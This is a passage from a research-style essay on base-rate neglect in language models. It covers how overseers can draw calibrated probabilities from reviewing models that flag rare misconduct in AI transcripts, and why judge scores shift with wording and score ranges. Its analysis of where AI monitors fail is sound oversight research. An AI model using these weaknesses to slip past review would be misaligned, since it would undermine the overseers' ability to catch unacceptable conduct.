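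For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas combined the successful and unsuccessful states into a single direction and turned the direct run's activations towards it. Across 25 tasks in arithmetic, logic and other fields, Llama's average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for its own chains of thought. But they needed the correct answer to decide which states counted as successful, so the method selects for that answer. When they averaged the directions over a whole task, accuracy fell back to 46%. They have shown that a small internal change can lead a model to the right answer, but not that the model had that answer before it wrote its reasoning. None of the tasks was a standard base-rate problem.

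If base-rate neglect had its own direction in a model's activations, researchers might be able to subtract it. Huang and colleagues tried this technique, known as activation steering, on whole families of biases and reported that it reduced biased responses by 26% to 32%. Base-rate neglect was one of 30 types of judgement bias in their data, but they give no separate steering result for it.

The paper's control experiment undermines even the general claim. At a fixed steering strength, the learned direction for judgement biases lowered Llama's bias score by 0.121, while random directions lowered it by 0.111. For Qwen, the random directions lowered the score slightly more (0.123 against 0.120). None of the eight comparisons, across four families of bias and two models, showed a statistically significant difference. Almost any disturbance of the right size seems to reduce the score, so the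 result does not show where a bias is located inside the model. At the settings chosen for the main evaluation, steering against judgement biases also lowered Qwen's scores on 25 tests of general ability by an average of 19 percentage points.

### The missing comparison of percentages and counts

No published study appears to have used probes to compare base-rate problems stated in percentages with the same problems stated in natural frequencies. The experiment is feasible on open models. The models would have to answer directly, because written steps would put the result into the text, and the problems would have to be hard enough to produce some errors. The numbers would also have to vary so that the posterior did not simply track the base rate or the hit rate. Otherwise, a probe could succeed by detecting one of those rates instead of the posterior.

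If the two formats share a representation of the posterior, a probe trained on the percentage versions should predict the posterior in the count versions, and the reverse. Notation-specific clues could still affect the result, so the decisive test would be to swap activations between runs. Suppose a model reads one problem in percentages, with an answer of 8%, and another in counts, with an answer of 50%. If copying the activations that encode the posterior from the second run into the first shifted the answer towards 50%, and random changes of the same size did not, the two formats would share a quantity that the model uses.

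The experiment could also help explain any advantage of counts. If counts help by saving steps, the posterior should become readable in earlier layers when the problem uses them, and short percentages should have much the same effect. If the posterior could not be read in either format until the model had written out its calculation, that would suggest the model normally computes it by writing out the steps.

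## How should overseers ask models for probabilities?

Overseers should keep the base rate separate from the evidence, combine the two with ordinary arithmetic, and check the results against cases with known outcomes. Direct evidence supports only parts of this advice. Most experiments used textbook problems or quiz questions, whereas oversight means judging whether an AI system's output or conduct is acceptable. The overseer may be a person or another system, and often relies on a second model to read and score the first one's work.

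### A million transcripts

Suppose an AI system produces a million transcripts and does something unacceptable in 100 of them. A reviewing model flags 95% of the bad transcripts and 1% of the rest. It flags 95 bad transcripts and 9,999 acceptable ones, so only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, or about 0.9%. An overseer who neglects the base rate might treat each flag as almost proof of misconduct.

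A higher hit rate would barely help. If the reviewer caught all 100 bad transcripts, the share of flags that are real would rise only to 1.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 8.7%. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

The point comes from Axelsson (2000), *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which imagines a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, including 20 that bear traces of a break-in. Even a detector that catches every trace needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector that catches only 70% of the traces would still have 58% of its alarms be real. Axelsson also expected operators to stop responding to alarms that are mostly false, but relied on studies of power stations,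 paper mills and ships because nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

Axelsson assumed his figures, but a real security centre has since produced similar ones. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that the centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks, 27% were attempts that failed, and 49% correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate explanation. Overseers of AI systems also have to decide whether a failed attempt counts as bad before they can state a base rate.

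A flag is useful even when it is probably false. In the transcript example, it raises the chance of misconduct from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106, and it leaves 10,094 transcripts to examine instead of a million. A second reviewer with the same error rates but independent errors would flag about 90 of the 95 bad transcripts and 100 of the 9,999 acceptable ones, so 47% of the transcripts flagged twice would be bad. Running the same model again with the same prompt would probably repeat many of the same mistakes, so its second flag would be much weaker evidence of misconduct.

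### Counting the base rate twice

An overseer can also mistakenly apply the base rate twice. Suppose the reviewing model's estimate already accounts for a base rate of 1 bad transcript in 10,000, and it correctly gives a flagged transcript a 0.94% chance of being bad. If the overseer treats that figure as a measure of the evidence alone and combines it with the base rate again, the result is about one in a million. This is roughly ten thousand times too low, so the overseer may never open the transcript.

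Sometimes the overseer does need to adjust a model's probability. Developers often test reviewers on collections in which half the cases are bad. In such a collection, 95 of every 96 flags would be real, so a score of 99% would be correct there and far too high in ordinary use. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the adjustment:

corrected odds = stated odds × (real prior odds ÷ prior odds the model assumed)

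Here the stated odds are 95 to 1, the assumed prior odds are 1 to 1, and the real prior odds are 1 to 9,999, which again gives 0.94%. If the model had already assumed the real base rate, the fraction in brackets would be 1 and the score would need no change.

The overseer often doesn't know what base rate the model assumed. A model may also lean towards one answer for reasons unrelated to any base rate. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone who will "probably" be at a party "might" be there. They measured each model's accuracy separately on questions whose right answer was yes and questions whose right answer was no, and used the lower figure as its score. Only nine models beat chance, because most favoured one answer regardless of the logic. Researchers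 can estimate such a lean by giving the model an input without content, and then divide it out of the model's probabilities. That corrects a lean towards yes, but it does not reveal what share of transcripts the model assumed were bad.

### Four ways to ask

The table shows how four ways of asking would express the probability that a flagged transcript is bad.

| Way of asking | Form of the 0.94% chance | Main difficulty |
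|---|---|---|
| One stated number from 0 to 100 | 1 | Models use only a few of the available numbers |
| Probability of an output token, such as "yes" | 0.0094 | The value depends on the rest of the prompt |
| A word from a ten-step scale | "No chance" | The lowest step covers everything from 0% to 10% |
| Separate questions, with the arithmetic in code | Base rate 0.01%, hit rate 95%, false-alarm rate 1% | The result is only as good as the three inputs |

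The easiest way to get a probability from a model is to ask it to state a number. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, then rate their confidence from 0 to 100. For every model, three values made up at least 78% of the responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. When GPT-5.2 gave 95, it was right 85% of the time.

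A scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better. On a measure where 1 means the stated confidence captures all the information available, GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. But that scale would be a poor choice for rare misconduct because its smallest step is 5%. Asking how many of 10,000 similar transcripts would be bad might work better, but Dai and Wang did not test questions like that.

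The wording of the request also affects the confidence a model states. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that stated confidence changed more when researchers reworded the request for confidence (stability score 0.913) than when they reworded the prompt asking for an answer to the same question (0.986). In tests of three small open models, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that cues about attitude in the prompt raised stated confidence, but telling the models to match their internal probabilities made no significant difference. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models give more confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the same answer attributed to the user. An overseer who asks a model to check its own work could therefore get a higher number just because the prompt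 presents the work as the model's.

Token probabilities don't cluster at round numbers the way models' stated probabilities do, but they depend heavily on context. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, without reasoning before the answer. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, changed only the text before the answer, and measured the answer's token probability. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

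The change also affected how well token probabilities ranked the answers. They scored a right answer higher than a wrong one 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time in the original prompt. Stated confidence did so 70% of the time, so which method looked better depended on the prompt Kim and Kang used to measure token probabilities. Ranking changed much less on multiple-choice questions. In preliminary four-option tests, *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) found token probabilities better calibrated than stated numbers. Token probabilities may therefore suit a fixed yes-or-no verdict, provided the provider makes them available and the overseer reads them in the exact prompt the reviewer will use.

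Kim and Kang also had the models state their confidence in answers supplied by the researchers, which is closer to what a reviewer does. The models gave correct answers only 5.6 points more confidence than plausible wrong ones. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of pairs and the wrong answer more in 22%. These models were small and could not reason before responding, so stronger reviewers may do better.

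Asking for words such as "likely" adds a step in which probabilities are translated into words and back. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, had 19 models choose a word for a number and then, in a separate query, a number for that word. On average, GPT-5.5 came back to within 4.5 points of the starting number, Claude Haiku 4.5 to within 15 and Llama 3 8B to within 28. For comparison, answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25.

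A prompt can define its probability words as numeric ranges, as in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), where "Likely" means 60% to 70%. The scale's lowest step, "No chance", covers both the base rate in the transcript example and the probability after a flag, so a reviewer that used the scale correctly would give the same answer before and after finding the evidence.

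Separate questions keep that information. The overseer takes the base rate from records, asks the model how often a bad transcript would contain this evidence and how often an acceptable one would (the false-alarm rate), and uses code to calculate the probability. The result is especially sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate. If a model estimates it at 0.1% when it is really 1%, the result is 8.7% instead of 0.9%. Such an error is easy to make because most people and models are poor at judging the difference between two small percentages. In 2024, GPT-4o gave contradictory answers when Li and Rui asked it for conditional probabilities of this kind. Overseers should measure the false-alarm rate wherever they can.

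### Scores from judging models

Many overseers ask for a score rather than a probability. A score of 8 out of 10 does not mean an 80% chance that the work is acceptable, and it can change for reasons unrelated to the work.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had models mark the same answers, changing only the range of allowed scores, and converted all the marks to a scale from 0 to 100. Across 12 alternative ranges, 14% of GPT-5-mini's marks differed by more than 10 points from those it gave with a range of 0 to 5. The model usually gave full marks with the 0-to-5 range, but when the range was 6.2 to 7.2, it most often gave 7.0, which converts to 80.

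Telling GPT-5-mini to give the maximum mark to a fully correct or excellent answer helped most where correctness was clear. With a range of 6.2 to 7.2, this instruction cut the share of marks that moved by more than 10 points from 65% to 3% on mathematics problems, but only from 97% to 72% on open-ended requests. Stronger judges generally gave more stable marks. When the range changed to 0.74 to 1.48, 5% of Qwen3.7-Plus's marks and 13% of GPT-5.4's moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99% of Llama 3.1 8B's.

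Safety judgments also depend on how the overseer phrases the rules. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) had models decide whether an AI agent's conduct complied with a written policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. After subtracting the rate at which the models contradicted themselves on an identical prompt, up to 9.1% of verdicts flipped, depending on the model and the change. Between 18% and 43% of all flips occurred in clear cases where the policy's meaning had not changed. The four main judges were small, cheap models such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model, showed no excess flips from rewording.

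Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. But even a small effect would matter when misconduct is rare. If a new wording led the reviewer to flag one more acceptable transcript in every 100, the number of false alarms would double and the share of flags that identify real misconduct would halve, to less than 0.5%.

Many other details can shift a score. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, list seven, including a claim that the answer came from GPT-4, added citations, and a note that 92% of reviewers found it helpful. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the score options and of the criteria can affect scores. Judging models also tend to avoid the ends of a scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines this tendency in clinical scoring, where the extreme cases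 matter most. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) proposes reweighting scores to correct for a model's bias towards certain numbers. This can make scores more comparable, but it can't show how often a transcript with a given score is actually bad.

### Why consistent answers can still be wrong

Coherent probabilities can still be badly calibrated, meaning they don't match how often the events happen. An overseer who wrongly assumed that half of all transcripts were bad would give every flagged transcript a 99% chance of being bad and a 1% chance of being acceptable. These probabilities add up to 100% and follow from Bayes' rule, so they would pass any test of coherence. But the overseer would expect almost 10,000 bad transcripts among the 10,094 flagged and find only 95.

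A useful reviewer has to rank bad transcripts above acceptable ones as well as be calibrated. If 0.01% of transcripts were bad, a reviewer that gave every transcript a 0.01% chance of being bad would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find the bad ones.

Cases with known outcomes can reveal both failures. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used such cases to fit a number c to each probability word in a model's answers. For an answer with one such word, the method minimises

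loss = −z × log(c) − (1 − z) × log(1 − c)

where z is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If a model uses "likely" in 100 answers and 70 are right, the average loss is lowest when c is 0.70. The word then means whatever the model's record shows, not what a dictionary or a group of human readers would suggest. The fitted number still includes the share of right answers in the fitting data, so it will be too high if the model moves on to harder questions. Kim and Kang likewise found that a correction fitted to token probabilities in one prompt did not carry over to another.

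When misconduct is rare, labelled examples of it are hard to collect. If an overseer read 1,000 randomly chosen flagged transcripts, about nine would be bad. Without using Bayes' rule, this estimates the share of flags that are correct, but it doesn't show how many bad transcripts the reviewer missed. In the example, the reviewer missed five among 989,906 unflagged transcripts, so random sampling would almost never find one. To measure the hit rate, the overseer needs a separate set of known bad transcripts that resemble the misconduct that occurs in practice.

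The labels may be wrong. If the people checking those 1,000 flags wrongly marked 1% of the acceptable transcripts as bad, they would add about ten false cases to the nine real ones and roughly double the apparent success rate.

### A procedure and the evidence for it

The findings suggest a four-step procedure. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others, and none of the experiments described here tested the whole procedure on real oversight work.

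| Step | Evidence | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| State the base rate | Jhang's models of late 2026 used stated base rates almost perfectly in short problems; GPT-4o in 2024 often ignored one beside a telling description | That current models do as well with long, messy transcripts |
| Ask about the evidence separately | GPT-4o's estimate for Li and Rui's graduate student improved when the prompt spelled out the parts, but the inputs were unreliable | That a reviewing model can estimate how often evidence of misconduct appears in good and bad transcripts |
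| Compute outside the model | Code brought answers close to exact in the experiments by Nafar and Filbry and their colleagues | That the gain matters when the inputs themselves are uncertain |
| Check against known outcomes | Dai and Wang, and Kim and Kang, found large gaps between confidence and accuracy | That labelled cases from the past resemble future misconduct |

The best argument for the procedure is that an overseer can inspect and change each input. If the base rate were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the chance that a flagged transcript is bad would be 8.7%. At 1 in 100,000, it would be 0.09%. The overseer can calculate these figures without asking the model again, as long as the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. If the model gives only a final probability, the overseer can't tell which input to change.

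For a new kind of misconduct, however, there may be no records from which to estimate a base rate. The best option is then to calculate the result for several plausible base rates. If the results range from 0.09% to 8.7%, the overseer should report that range, because a single figure would hide the uncertainty.

Splitting up the evidence can also introduce errors. Suppose a transcript contains two suspicious remarks, each ten times as common in bad transcripts as in acceptable ones. Together they multiply the odds that the transcript is bad by 100 if they are independent, but by little more than 10 if one nearly always accompanies the other. Code that multiplies separate likelihood ratios ignores this overlap, which a model reading the whole transcript might take into account.

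An overseer with plenty of labelled cases may therefore do better to ask for one overall score and measure how often transcripts with each score turn out to be bad. Separate questions are more useful when labelled cases are scarce, but they then give only a rough estimate. Doing the arithmetic in code matters less for accuracy than it did in 2023, because current models that write out their steps can apply Bayes' rule themselves. The main benefit of using code now is that the overseer can check the calculation.

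The overseer also has to decide whether the model or code will apply the base rate. If code will apply it, the prompt should ask only how well the evidence fits each possibility. If the prompt also mentions the base rate, the model may include it in its answer, and the code would then count it again. The prompt should also leave out other reviewers' verdicts, since wrong suggestions lowered accuracy on probability puzzles. Overseers still need labelled cases and can't rely on rewording the question instead, because answers often change between wordings even when most of them are right.

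### Reports for human readers

Even if a model handles percentages and counts equally well, the person reading its report may not. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, tested 577 medical students. About a third solved a problem stated in percentages, while 68% solved one stated in natural frequencies (counts). After an hour's training, the students still did better with counts, with 89% solving that problem and 64% solving the one in percentages. The two problems had different stories and numbers, so the gap before training does not come from the format alone.

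Counts become awkward when there is a second piece of evidence. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) reports a trial in which 329 medical and psychology students got the same problem both as counts (natural frequencies) and as odds. The numbers came from the mammography problem, so 8 of 10 infected people and 95 of 990 uninfected people test positive. In the odds version, the odds of infection start at 10 to 990, and each positive test multiplies them by eight.

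| Question | Correct with natural frequencies | Correct with odds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of infection after one positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| Chance of infection after two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

With odds, the second test only requires multiplying by eight again, which changes the odds from 80:990 to 640:990. With counts, the students had to turn "8 of 10" and "95 of 990" back into rates and apply them to the 8 and the 95 people who had already tested positive, which leaves about 6 infected people out of 15. The calculation assumes that the two tests make mistakes independently.

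Students also found odds harder to understand, and many got the first number right but the second wrong, as in 80 to 920. They rated the same test as more accurate when it was described in odds, so a report that gives an overseer only a likelihood ratio could make a reviewing model look more accurate than it is.

Only about one student in ten solved the two-test question with odds, and about one in twenty with counts, so a report should not leave this calculation to its reader. The software can do the calculation and give the result in counts. For example, about 95 of the 10,094 transcripts flagged once are bad, as are about 90 of the 190 flagged twice by independent reviewers. The software can then add the likelihood ratio for readers who expect to get more evidence. This recommendation extrapolates from students solving medical problems, and people who oversee AI systems may be better with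 numbers.

Overseers should ask for a number alongside any verbal probability, because models and people interpret the words differently. Petridis and colleagues found that models assigned "possible" a probability of about 51% on average, compared with about 37% for people in earlier studies. Models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher probabilities than people did. If a model describes misconduct as "unlikely", a human reader will tend to assume a lower risk than the model would assign to that word.
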